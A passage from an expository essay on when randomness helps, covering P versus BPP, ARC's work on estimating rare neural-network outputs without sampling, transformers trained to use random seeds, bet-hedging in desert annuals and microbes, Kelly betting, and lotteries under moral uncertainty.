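Steinhardt also argued that thinking about random choices helps people solve problems. Suppose 100 cables connect the computers in an office, and an engineer wants to divide the computers into two groups so that at least half the cables run between the groups. If a coin toss decides each computer's group, each cable has an even chance of running between the groups, so the average number that do is 50. Some division must do at least as well as that average. Yudkowsky's side uses this averaging argument against randomising, but here it proves that a good solution exists. The engineer can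 find one without a coin by placing the computers one at a time, each in the group where it adds more cables between the groups. For many harder problems, according to Steinhardt, mathematicians have proved in a similar way that an object exists but either have no deterministic way to construct it or found one only much later.

In another of his cases, this one outside computing, a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can't agree on an ordinary sale, but if the buyer pays $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the object, both gain $50 on average. As with the factory's smoke permit, the lottery helps because a limit, here the buyer's budget, rules out the outcome they would otherwise choose.

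### P versus BPP

Complexity theorists have formalised the question of whether efficient algorithms, meaning those that run in polynomial time, ever need randomness. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *BPP* is the class that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with only a small chance of error on every input. Every problem in P is also in BPP. If the two classes are equal, every problem in BPP also has an efficient deterministic algorithm.

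A randomised algorithm can, for example, test whether two complicated algebraic expressions are always equal. It subtracts one from the other to get a polynomial, then gives each variable a random whole number from 1 to 2,000. If the expressions differ and the polynomial's degree is at most 20, then by the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* the probability that the result is zero is at most 20/2,000, or 1 per cent. Ten independent tests reduce the chance of missing a difference to at most 10⁻²⁰.

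A non-zero polynomial of degree 20 in one variable can be zero at no more than 20 points, so testing 21 fixed values is enough and no randomness is needed. With 50 variables, the equivalent grid of fixed values has about 10⁶⁶ points. A fast deterministic method would have to avoid checking the whole grid, and nobody knew one that works for all expressions.

A version of the averaging argument shows that good fixed choices exist. Suppose repetition has reduced a randomised algorithm's chance of error below 2^−*n* for every input of *n* bits. Across all 2^*n* inputs, a random string of coin tosses then gives fewer than one wrong answer on average, so some string must give none. A program with that string built in would be deterministic and always right for inputs of that length, but finding such a string quickly is difficult.

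Steinhardt saw this as a serious problem for the view that randomness never helps, because if that view were simply true, P = BPP should be easy to prove. Most researchers expect P = BPP to hold, but decades of work have not produced a proof. He added that a proof would probably rely on good pseudorandom numbers and not on careful reasoning about which inputs are likely, in which case the deterministic algorithm would work by imitating the random one. Yudkowsky could answer that pseudorandom algorithms are deterministic, as he had pointed out, and that their only merit is that they avoid predictably bad choices.

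Some readers objected that a deterministic algorithm should also be allowed rare errors, for instance on inputs that hardly ever occur. Steinhardt replied that this requires a distribution over inputs, which the problem doesn't include. He also considered an agent that gives each program a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. If a correct algorithm exists, a fairly short program can compare it with a faulty one and search for an input on which they differ. The agent must therefore give that input a certain minimum probability, so any algorithm whose overall chance of error is below that minimum is correct on every input.

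In 2026, researchers and AI systems removed the randomness from several well-known algorithms. Five researchers found a deterministic algorithm that uses many processors at once to very quickly pair everyone in one group with an acceptable partner in another. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, described finding one as a central problem in the field since the 1980s. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that in October OpenAI released AI-written proofs of hundreds of results. One shows that randomness does not let algorithms solve more problems when their memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A version for the proof checker Lean followed, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a deterministic method for factorising polynomials over prime fields.

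In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that only a randomised algorithm had achieved this before. The main ideas came from an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem had been open for decades, though the practical gain may be small because the earlier deterministic algorithm was already almost as fast.

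Whether P equals BPP still appeared to be an open question in late November 2026. A resolution is not in the list of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science. On 24 November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow still described testing whether a polynomial is zero as solvable in polynomial time by a randomised algorithm. A proof that P = BPP would have provided a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

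Even that proof would not remove every advantage of randomness, because P versus BPP concerns problems where the whole input is available at the start. Suppose a computer has fast memory for 100 pages of data and must discard one whenever it needs a page that isn't there. An adversary who knows a deterministic rule can always request the page it has just discarded. In the worst case, the rule fetches 100 times as many pages as a planner who knew every request in advance. The best randomised rules keep the ratio to about 5.2 on average, if the adversary can't see their random choices. More computing power can't close this gap, because the gap comes from what the adversary can predict.

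### Estimating an average without sampling

Random sampling is also a standard way to estimate an average. A shopkeeper who checks her takings every seventh day may see only Sundays, but picking days at random will give her a fair picture of the week. The typical error depends on the number of samples and on how much the quantity varies. If a program outputs 0 or 1 about equally often, running it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives its average output to within about 0.005. This method doesn't require understanding the program. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that random points are valuable for this reason when a function is too complicated to analyse.

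The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to make estimates without sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, starts with the problem of estimating how often an AI model's output would be catastrophic. If such outputs are very rare, random tests are unlikely to find one. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately with about a million tests and multiply the results, using about three million tests in total.

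This shortcut still uses random samples, so the example shows the value of understanding the problem's structure more than it shows a fault in sampling. The shortcut also depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the shortcut's estimate.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that structure can always replace sampling. It holds that for every neural network there is an explanation, not much longer than the description of the network itself, that lets an estimator match random sampling. If sampling would use *N* runs of the network, the estimator may take about as much time as those *N* runs, and its squared error must be no more than

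Var / *N*,

where Var is the variance of the network's output. This is the error that sampling has on average. Since an explanation could cheat by just stating the answer, the full version asks the estimator to do this well on average over many questions about the same network.

The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces the average from how the network works. ARC doesn't define this formally. In its example, a rough analysis suggests that a program's average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. If there are 2^*n* possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^*n*, because it doesn't assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. A mechanistic estimator can therefore do much worse than sampling if it lacks the right explanation of the program's behaviour.

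ARC argues that a good explanation would fix such errors. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1, where each *x* is a random bit. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so an analysis that treated them as independent would put the probability of outputting 1 at 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both halves use *x*₂. Anyone told about the shared bit can correct the estimate without running the circuit. In support, ARC quotes Yudkowsky's principle from *Worse Than Random*: if an estimator does worse than random sampling, the explanation must have left out some structure.

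The goal is only to match sampling because some facts have no explanation. For example, a circuit might depend on only ten of its input bits and, by chance, output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. The estimator then has to try the settings, and if it has time for only half, it will do just slightly better than sampling.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first substantial success. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the version ARC used, replaces negative results with zero. ARC estimated the average output of such networks with random weights. If a single unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. A formula gives this value directly, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.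 ARC's method extends this idea through the whole network, using the averages, variances and more complicated correlations in one layer to estimate those in the next.

For a fixed depth and accuracy, the running time of ARC's method grows more slowly with the network's width than that of sampling, by a factor equal to the width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling with *N* runs is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1/*N*, but with a similar amount of arithmetic ARC's method sometimes came within 30 per cent of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N*.

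However, the method relies on the network's weights being random, and random networks do nothing useful. Training can create correlations that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. The method also scales worse with depth than sampling does, and it often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. The result shows that deduction can beat sampling for one broad class of networks, but the general principle remains a conjecture.

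### Neural networks that learn to use a coin

If randomness helps only against the worst case, a learning system should start to use it only when its training emphasises the worst case. Von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, using the kind of neural network behind most language models. They gave each model a string of random bits, the seed, along with its ordinary input. Training could lead the model to use the seed or ignore it.

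One task was to remember a list of items with too little memory to store them all. Suppose the list has 20 items and there is room for ten. A model that always stores the first ten answers every question about them correctly and fails on every question about the rest. A model that stores ten at random has an even chance of answering each question correctly. If all questions are equally likely, both models are right half the time, but the worst-case success rate is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

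No method can improve on 0.5 in the worst case. This follows from a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. If *L*(*x*, *r*) is the loss on input *x* with seed *r*, then for any distribution of inputs

min over *r* of E[*L*(*X*, *r*)] ≤ E[*L*(*X*, *R*)] ≤ max over *x* of E[*L*(*x*, *R*)],

where *X* is a random input and *R* a random seed. The first inequality is the averaging argument again, since some fixed seed does at least as well on average as a random one. Together they mean that a randomised method's worst case is never better than the best deterministic method's average, which here is 0.5.

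To move gradually from the average to the worst case, the researchers averaged each input's loss over several seeds, raised it to a power *q*, averaged over the inputs and took the *q*th root. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on one input and 1 on another, while a second has an average loss of 0.5 on both. Both score 0.5 with *q* = 1, but with *q* = 100 the first scores 0.99 and the second still scores 0.5, so training favours the second.

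The models behaved as this predicts. With *q* = 1, their outputs did not depend on the seed, so they were either always right or always wrong on a given input. In the memory task, they began to use the seed when *q* reached about 16, and with higher values they had some chance of success on every input. In a second task, the model had to give each of ten points in a ring one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched, and each point could exchange information only with its neighbours. In a third task, an agent searched a grid for treasure. When trained for hard cases, it explored the grid differently with different seeds, then went straight to the treasure on its second attempt. It did far better than the ordinary agent when the treasure was in an awkward place, and nearly as well on average.

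In the first two tasks, running a randomised model with several seeds and taking the majority answer raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent, even on difficult inputs. Part of this gain comes from the extra computation. Several runs of the memory model can store different items, so together they remember more than a single run. A set of deterministic models, each with its own fixed rule for what to store, could do the same. Training on several seeds multiplied memory use and training time by roughly the number of seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues tried the method only on small models and simple tasks.

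## Populations and copies that face the same risk

Sprouting at random times can protect a family of plants from a bad year, much as random pivots protect a sorting program from a badly ordered list. This can work even though the weather is not an opponent and its odds may never change.

An annual plant lives for one season and leaves only seeds. In a desert, a seed that sprouts before a wet season may leave several new seeds, while one that sprouts before a drought leaves none. A seed can also lie dormant in the soil for another year. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), Dan Cohen worked out what share of the seeds should sprout each year. Biologists call this strategy of sprouting only some of the seeds *bet-hedging*, which means varying the behaviour or form of related organisms so that no single kind of year wipes out the whole lineage.

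### A third of the seeds

In a simple version of Cohen's model, good and bad years are equally likely. A sprouted seed leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If a share *f* of a large number of seeds sprouts each year, the population multiplies by 4*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 3*f* in a good year and by 1 − *f* in a bad one. After *G* good years and *B* bad ones, it has multiplied by

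(1 + 3*f*)^*G* × (1 − *f*)^*B*.

The order of the years makes no difference. Over a long period about half of them are good, so the typical growth factor per year is

√[(1 + 3*f*)(1 − *f*)] = √(1 + 2*f* − 3*f*²).

This is the *geometric mean* of the two yearly factors, the square root of their product. It is highest at *f* = 1/3, where it equals √(4/3), or about 1.15.

| Share that sprouts | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two factors | Long-run growth per year |
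|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1/3 | × 2 | × 0.67 | 1.33 | 15% |
| 1/2 | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 2/3 | × 3 | × 0.33 | 1.67 | 0% |
| All | × 4 | × 0 | 2 | Dies out |

The ordinary average rises with the fraction of seeds that sprout, but it is a poor guide to what usually happens. If every seed always sprouts, a line that starts with one seed has an expected size of 1,024 seeds after ten years. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024 the line has died out by then, and in the remaining case it has over a million seeds.

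Cohen's own model also lets dormant seeds die. If a fifth of them die each year, the best share to sprout rises to 37.5 per cent, and the population only just holds steady in the long run.

If *p* is the chance that a seed stays dormant, the expression under the square root becomes 4*p* − 3*p*², which is also the absent-minded driver's payoff. Its maximum is 4/3, at *p* = 2/3. The seeds have to use the same probability in both kinds of year, just as the driver had to at both junctions.

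### Why each seed needs its own coin

Suppose the seeds carry the same genes, lie in the same soil and cannot affect one another. Any deterministic rule based on what they have in common makes all of them sprout or none of them. One coin toss a year for the whole population is no better. If it made all the seeds sprout together one year in three, the line would have a one in six chance of dying out each year. Chance has to act on each seed separately, so that about a third of them sprout every year. Small accidents of growth can provide this randomness if they are unrelated to the coming weather.

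Separate tosses for each seed are an imperfect substitute for coordination. With only three seeds, all three sprout with probability 1/27, and half of those times a bad year follows. A parent plant that gave exactly one seed in three a thin coat would avoid this risk. *Courting disaster* (Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby, 2014) describes plants that do something similar by imposing different lengths of dormancy on their seeds. With 30 seeds, such a plant has almost no advantage, because the chance that separate tosses make all of them sprout is about one in 200 trillion.

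Bet-hedging also doesn't require variety. A plant could make every seed tougher, so that each leaves fewer offspring in good years but some in bad ones. Biologists call this *conservative* bet-hedging, and the mixture of sprouting and dormant seeds *diversified* bet-hedging. If tough seeds left 1.5 offspring in a good year and 1.2 in a bad one, a population of only these seeds would grow by 34 per cent a year, more than twice as fast as the best mixture.

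### When each seed has its own luck

Now suppose that mice rather than droughts destroy the sprouted seeds, and that each seed's fate is independent of the others'. A sprouted seed still leaves 4 seeds half the time and none otherwise. But in a large population about half of the sprouted seeds succeed every year, so the annual growth factor is always 2*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + *f*. Growth is highest when all the seeds sprout, and the population then doubles every year. Each seed faces the same odds as before, so the case for randomising came entirely from the seeds succeeding or failing together.

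Real risks are often partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between the fates of two sprouted seeds in the same year, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match, and suppose that as many seeds fail in a good year as succeed in a bad one. The product of the two yearly factors is then 1 + 2*f* − (4ρ − 1)*f*², and the best share to sprout is

*f* = 1/(4ρ − 1) if ρ is above 1/2, and *f* = 1 otherwise.

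If 93 per cent of sprouted seeds succeed in good years and 7 per cent in bad ones, ρ is about 0.75 and half the seeds should sprout. If the figures are 85 and 15 per cent, ρ is just under 0.5 and all the seeds should sprout. In this example, a modest amount of independent luck removes the reason to hedge, even though good and bad years still differ greatly.

Ratcliff and colleagues simulated populations of a million organisms, each of form A or form B. Occasionally, a disaster killed every A or every B in a patch of territory. One type of organism always produced offspring of the opposite form, and another did so only rarely. Rapid switching was most valuable when the whole population lived in a single patch and so faced the same disasters, and less valuable when the population was spread across up to 10,000 separate patches. The type that switched fastest followed a deterministic rule, so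 variety protected it without any randomness in its behaviour.

The advantage could also reverse when each disaster had a 90 per cent chance of killing the same form as the last one. Slower change then usually did better for the ordinary reason that past disasters helped predict later ones, so offspring that resembled the survivors were likely to survive the next disaster too.

Independent luck can even favour taking more risk. In simulations by Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019, *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*), strategies with more variable payoffs evolved where individuals' fortunes were less correlated. This can happen when a large payoff brings disproportionately more offspring, because gambling then raises an animal's expected number of offspring.

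### Kelly's bettor

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for gamblers that rests on the same mathematics. Suppose a bettor reinvests her winnings and each bet wins with probability *p*. A win pays *b* for every unit she stakes, on top of her stake, and a loss costs her the stake. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she always stakes the fraction

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

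Sprouting in a year that may be good or bad is a bet with *p* = 1/2 and *b* = 3, so the formula again gives 1/3. The bettor stakes a third of her money and keeps the rest, without tossing a coin. If she instead staked everything with probability 1/3, she would have a one in six chance of ruin in every round, like the plants whose seeds all depend on a single coin toss. When many seeds each sprout independently with probability 1/3, about a third of them sprout, so the seeds are divided in the same proportion as her money.

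Under Kelly's rule, probability matching can be a good policy. Suppose a bettor on the 70/30 cards must divide all her money between blue and red each time, and doubles whatever she puts on the right colour and loses the rest. She does best in the long run by putting 70 per cent on blue and 30 per cent on red, which makes her money grow by 8.6 per cent a card. If she put it all on blue, the first red card would leave her with nothing. The card-guessing subjects earned a fixed sum for each correct guess, so a wrong guess never reduced what they could win later.

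Information helps more than hedging here as well. With a perfect forecast, the seeds could sprout only before good years. The population would then quadruple in about half the years and stay the same in the rest, giving a long-run growth factor of 2 instead of 1.15. One bit of information about the outcome can at most double the growth factor, a limit that resembles the one Touchette and Lloyd found for controllers.

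The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's rule as right for every investor. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, summarise his argument that maximising long-run growth is best only for someone with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of her wealth equally. They consider the growth rule much better motivated in biology, where the lineages that grow fastest eventually make up nearly the whole population, regardless of anyone's preferences.

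### Probability matching from shared risk

Brennan and Lo use this growth argument to explain probability matching. In their model, each individual lives for one period, chooses action *a* with probability *f* or action *b* otherwise, and leaves offspring that inherit the same *f*. Every individual that chooses *a* leaves the same number of offspring, *x*ₐ, and every one that chooses *b* leaves *x*_b. A large population with the same *f* therefore multiplies by *f* *x*ₐ + (1 − *f*) *x*_b each period. The logarithm of its size, divided by the number of periods, approaches

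μ(*f*) = E[ln(*f* *x*ₐ + (1 − *f*) *x*_b)].

In their example, *a* yields three offspring and *b* none in 60 per cent of periods, and the reverse happens in the other 40 per cent. Then

μ(*f*) = ln 3 + 0.6 ln *f* + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.6/*f* = 0.4/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.6. The individuals that come to dominate match the odds, and their numbers grow by 53 per cent a period. Individuals that always choose *a* leave 1.8 offspring on average, but their line has a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten periods.

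If every individual instead had its own independent 60 per cent chance, always choosing *a* would be best for both the line and the individual. The population would multiply by 1.8 each generation, and Brennan and Lo calculate that after 50 generations it would be about 3,325 times as large as one that matched under shared risk.

Exact matching also depends on a wrong choice leaving no offspring. With the same 60/40 odds and three offspring for a right choice, the best *f* is 0.7 if a wrong choice leaves one offspring, and 1 if it leaves two, in which case nobody should randomise. For the desert seeds, the odds are even but the best share is a third, because a dormant seed does equally well in both kinds of year. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences may explain why experimenters find matching in some settings and not in others.

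This model differs greatly from card-guessing experiments. Its individuals choose once in a lifetime, and their lineage survives because relatives choose differently, whereas one person guessing a thousand cards can get any number wrong and carry on. Brennan and Lo say that if a choice has no effect on reproduction, as with prizes that are small compared with a person's wealth, natural selection does not act on it and the best *f* is undefined. Nearly all card experiments have such prizes. Evolution could still have left people with a general habit that they apply where it doesn't fit. But many matchers accept the better strategy once it is described to them, which suggests that the habit, if there is one, is easy to override.

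### Evidence from plants and microbes

Variety among relatives is easy to find but hard to trace to shared risk. In a 2011 review, Andrew Simons described six increasingly convincing kinds of evidence for hedging. The first three are a trait that might be a form of hedging, variation in the relevant part of the environment, and a genetic basis for the trait's variability. The fourth is that the differences affect survival or reproduction. The fifth is an experiment in which hedging raises geometric-mean fitness in a changing environment, and the sixth is a match between the observed amount of variety and what theory predicts.

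Few studies provide evidence far up this list. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compares fruit fly strains from Finland and Kenya. The strains differ in how much attraction to light varies between individuals, and this difference persists in the laboratory. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland. According to the paper, this is evidence of the first three kinds.

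Desert annuals provide some of the best field evidence. In a 22-year data set on ten species, those whose reproductive success varied most from year to year had the lowest average share of seeds sprouting, as expected from Cohen's model. These species also tended to be the most sensitive to rainfall during the growing season. However, ten species is a small sample, and a correlation across species doesn't show that holding seeds back benefits any one of them.

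Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, tested that directly in 20 populations of the winter annual *Clarkia xantiana*. They used 15 years of records and three years of field experiments on germination. Delayed germination increased long-term fitness in only seven populations. According to their model, the best share of seeds to germinate was two to five times the share that did. Populations that faced more risk did not hold back more seeds. The plants therefore delay germination far more than hedging can explain, and Siegmund and colleagues think other evolutionary pressures must contribute. Crowding, which their model left out, might be one of them, since a seed that waits may avoid competing with its relatives.

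Microbes allow more controlled tests. In one experiment, researchers engineered yeast cells to switch at random between two forms, each of which grew faster in one of two environments. They compared a population that switched often with one that switched rarely. The fast switchers grew more than the slow switchers when the environment changed often, but less when it changed rarely. The best amount of randomness thus depended on how long conditions lasted, much as in the simulations with repeated disasters.

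In another experiment, bet-hedging evolved in bacteria that initially lacked it. Researchers kept 12 populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* under conditions that repeatedly favoured new forms. At first, each new form came from a new mutation. In two populations, a type then evolved whose offspring switched rapidly between forms without further mutations. One of these types had nine mutations that its ancestor lacked, the last of which caused the rapid switching. Max Planck Society's *Bacteria expect the unexpected* (2009) describes this as the first time scientists had watched such a strategy evolve in the laboratory. Like the experiments that fed pigeons for varied pecking, this one rewarded variety by design. It shows that random switching can evolve under such conditions, but not how often they occur in nature. Ratcliff and colleagues say that data on the frequency and extent of natural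 disasters are scarce, and they offer their own placement of 22 published cases as hypotheses.

More recent work is still largely theoretical. When food conditions worsen, some cells in a population of genetically identical yeast stop growing until conditions improve, while others resume growth after a delay. George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, use a mathematical model to show that a mixture of the two maximises long-term fitness under a wide range of trade-offs between growth and delay. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (2026) considers random changes in behaviour during an animal's life as another way to cope with unpredictable conditions.

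Biologists don't fully agree on what counts as bet-hedging. The usual definition requires a trait to reduce variation in fitness but also lower average fitness. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with this definition and with a looser one that another researcher proposed in 2022. The disagreement matters for the evidence because if a trait raised average fitness and reduced variation, we could explain its advantage without a theory of risk.

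### Two copies and one bit

The difficulty the seeds face also arises for copies of an agent, without any growth or bad weather. Suppose someone makes two identical copies of an agent and puts them in identical rooms. Each must output 0 or 1, and they win a million dollars if their outputs differ. A deterministic policy makes both copies output the same bit, so they always lose. If each copy outputs 1 with probability *k*, using its own coin, they win with probability

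*k*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *k*)*k* = 2*k*(1 − *k*),

which is highest for a fair coin, at 1/2. A single coin that both copies could see would be useless, since they would again give the same answer.

The averaging argument covers only the shared coin, which amounts to a lottery between "both output 0" and "both output 1". Separate tosses can produce results that no such lottery can, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

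If the rooms had numbers, the copies could follow the rule "output 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2", which is deterministic and always wins. Any difference that both copies can use in the same way would work, such as a serial number or the order in which they woke up. One could therefore fairly describe the coin flip as an input that may differ between the copies, and the policy that reads it as deterministic. Even on this description, copies that have coins and no labels should use the coins.

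Labels become much more valuable as the number of copies grows. If ten copies each have to pick a different number from 1 to 10, they succeed about once in 2,800 attempts by choosing at random and every time by using labels. Random choice is more useful if the copies can see that they failed and try again. Two copies flipping fair coins need two rounds on average to get different answers, and they can then use those answers as labels.

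### Whose goal does the randomness serve?

The two copies share a goal, and both benefit when their outputs differ. The seeds are harder to describe because a seed that sprouts leaves two offspring on average and one that stays dormant leaves one, so dormancy looks like a sacrifice. In their 1982 work on "adaptive coin-flipping", William Cooper and Robert Kaplan interpreted this apparent sacrifice as a form of altruism. Brennan and Lo note that Alan Grafen later interpreted it differently, using another measure of fitness.

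The sacrifice does disappear if one counts a seed's offspring as a share of the next year's population. Suppose a third of *N* seeds sprout. There are then 2*N* seeds after a good year and 2*N*/3 after a bad one. A sprouted seed's offspring make up 4/(2*N*) of the population after a good year and none of it after a bad one, an average of 1/*N*. A dormant seed makes up 1/(2*N*) after a good year and 3/(2*N*) after a bad one, also an average of 1/*N*. Sprouting and staying dormant are therefore equally good for each seed, just as either side is equally good for the penalty kicker in equilibrium. If more than a third of the seeds sprouted, staying dormant would give the larger expected share, and if fewer did, sprouting would.

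A seed therefore gains nothing from sprouting at random. The genes that cause the randomness do benefit, because genes that made every seed sprout would vanish in the first bad year. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes two ways of being a generalist: an individual can cope with several environments, or a genotype can do so by producing different specialists. Random sprouting is the second kind, and it serves a goal only metaphorically.

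A single agent whose rewards add up has no reason to match the odds. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds with the odds from Brennan and Lo's example, but earns £3 for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one. As in the card task, it earns more on average by always choosing *a* than by matching. A wrong choice loses only that round's £3 and doesn't affect the other 99 rounds. Over many rounds the agent's total also stays close to the average, so the long-run argument that supported matching in a population supports always choosing *a* here.

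If each result multiplies what the agent has left, as it did for Kelly's bettor, the best policy depends on the agent's utility function. With logarithmic utility, the agent should divide its resources, which it can do without randomising. With utility proportional to final wealth, it should stake everything on a favourable bet every time, even though it will almost certainly end with nothing. Randomising would only lower its expected final wealth.

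A shared risk alone doesn't change this. Suppose a company runs 100 identical machines, and in each period either every machine set to *a* earns £3 or every machine set to *b* does, with the same 60/40 odds. If the company cares only about its average total, it should set them all to *a*, for an average of £180 a period. If it must earn at least £120 in every period to stay in business, it should set 60 machines to *a* and 40 to *b*, for an average of £156. It can assign the settings by serial number. Using a separate 60/40 coin flip for each machine would be worse, because fewer than 40 machines would be set to *b* in nearly half of all periods.

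## Random choice when the goal is uncertain

The company with 100 machines knew what it wanted and was unsure only which setting would pay. An agent can also know the odds and still be unsure what to aim at. Zollman's traveller, torn between leaving early to give a talk and leaving later to see his family, is in this position. Let *w* be the weight he gives his career, from 0 (only family counts) to 1 (only career counts). Leaving early is then worth *w* and leaving late 1 − *w*. A fair coin is worth

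0.5*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5

on every weighting. If he considers every weighting reasonable and judges each option by its lowest value, each flight is worth 0 and the coin 0.5.

This is Raiffa's coin again, with weights in place of the unknown share of red balls, and he may likewise regret following the coin once it has landed. The coin also stops helping if he becomes a little surer of the weights. Once he rules out weights below 0.6, leaving early is worth at least 0.6, more than any coin can guarantee.

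### Averaging, drawing lots and compromising

Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only his career should count here, and a 40 per cent chance that only his family should. He could also take a mid-morning flight, which would mean hurrying to the talk but would leave him part of the morning at home.

| | On the career view | On the family view | Average, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
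| Early flight | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Late flight | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mid-morning flight | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Lottery: early 60%, late 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

If he maximises the average, he takes the early flight. The averaging argument applies to goals just as it does to states of the world, so he gains nothing by tossing a coin. Drawing a goal at random in proportion to its probability is worth 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, the same calculation as for the card guessers, who lost money by randomising this way. The mid-morning flight is a compromise that beats the lottery on both views, though its average is below the early flight's.

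The average depends on a comparison that he may be unable to make. The table treats a missed talk on one view as being as bad as a missed morning on the other. If he doubles the numbers on the family view, the late flight has the highest average, at 0.80. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, note that there is no widely accepted way to compare values across moral theories, for instance between an absolute ban on eating pork and a theory that weighs up welfare. They add that a theory with very high stakes can dominate the average even if it is almost certainly false. If someone gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that theory could determine how they live.

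A lottery requires no such comparison. It selects a theory with a probability of 0.1 per cent one time in a thousand, however high the stakes are according to that theory. A lottery also avoids a fault in the rule of following the most likely theory. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism might divide that equally among ten versions of it, giving each 9 per cent. If they give egoism the other 10 per cent, they would have to follow egoism under that rule.

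### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and called the idea a kind of metaphor. Under the voting rule Newberry and Ord propose for it, the delegates bargain, each casts one vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Under majority rule, the traveller's 60 career delegates could impose the early flight. Under proportional chances, a failure to agree would lead to a lottery in which the two sides have chances of 0.60 and 0.40. All 100 delegates therefore gain by voting for the mid-morning flight, so the prospect of the lottery changes the outcome even though no lottery is held.

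If bargaining fails, a lottery may pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord accept this objection. They propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins, so the final choice isn't random. Real politicians would see through this, but the delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they don't.

It is also hard to say what such a parliament would decide. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent to one that also counts vertebrates, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals and 20 per cent to one that forbids pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends pork pie, while the dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think that her parliament would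 probably settle on lentil curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But linguine is the second choice of the human-welfare delegates, the first choice of the vertebrate delegates and acceptable to the opponents of pork. These three groups hold 90 per cent of the seats, and they would have little reason to give up linguine unless the remaining delegates could offer them something in a different decision.

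Newberry and Ord regard inconsistency as a more serious theoretical defect. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. Taking many decisions together reduces the problem, but a parliament that made all of a person's life decisions in one session would give little practical guidance.

Someone who can divide their resources between goals may not need a lottery or a parliament. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend them. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, and offer a bargaining account of why it makes sense. If every pound does as much good as the last, a 60/40 split achieves 0.60 of the good the whole sum could do on one view and 0.40 on the other, which matches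 the lottery's expected value without the risk. If the good done grows with the square root of the sum, the split achieves 0.77 and 0.63.

### Lotteries between people

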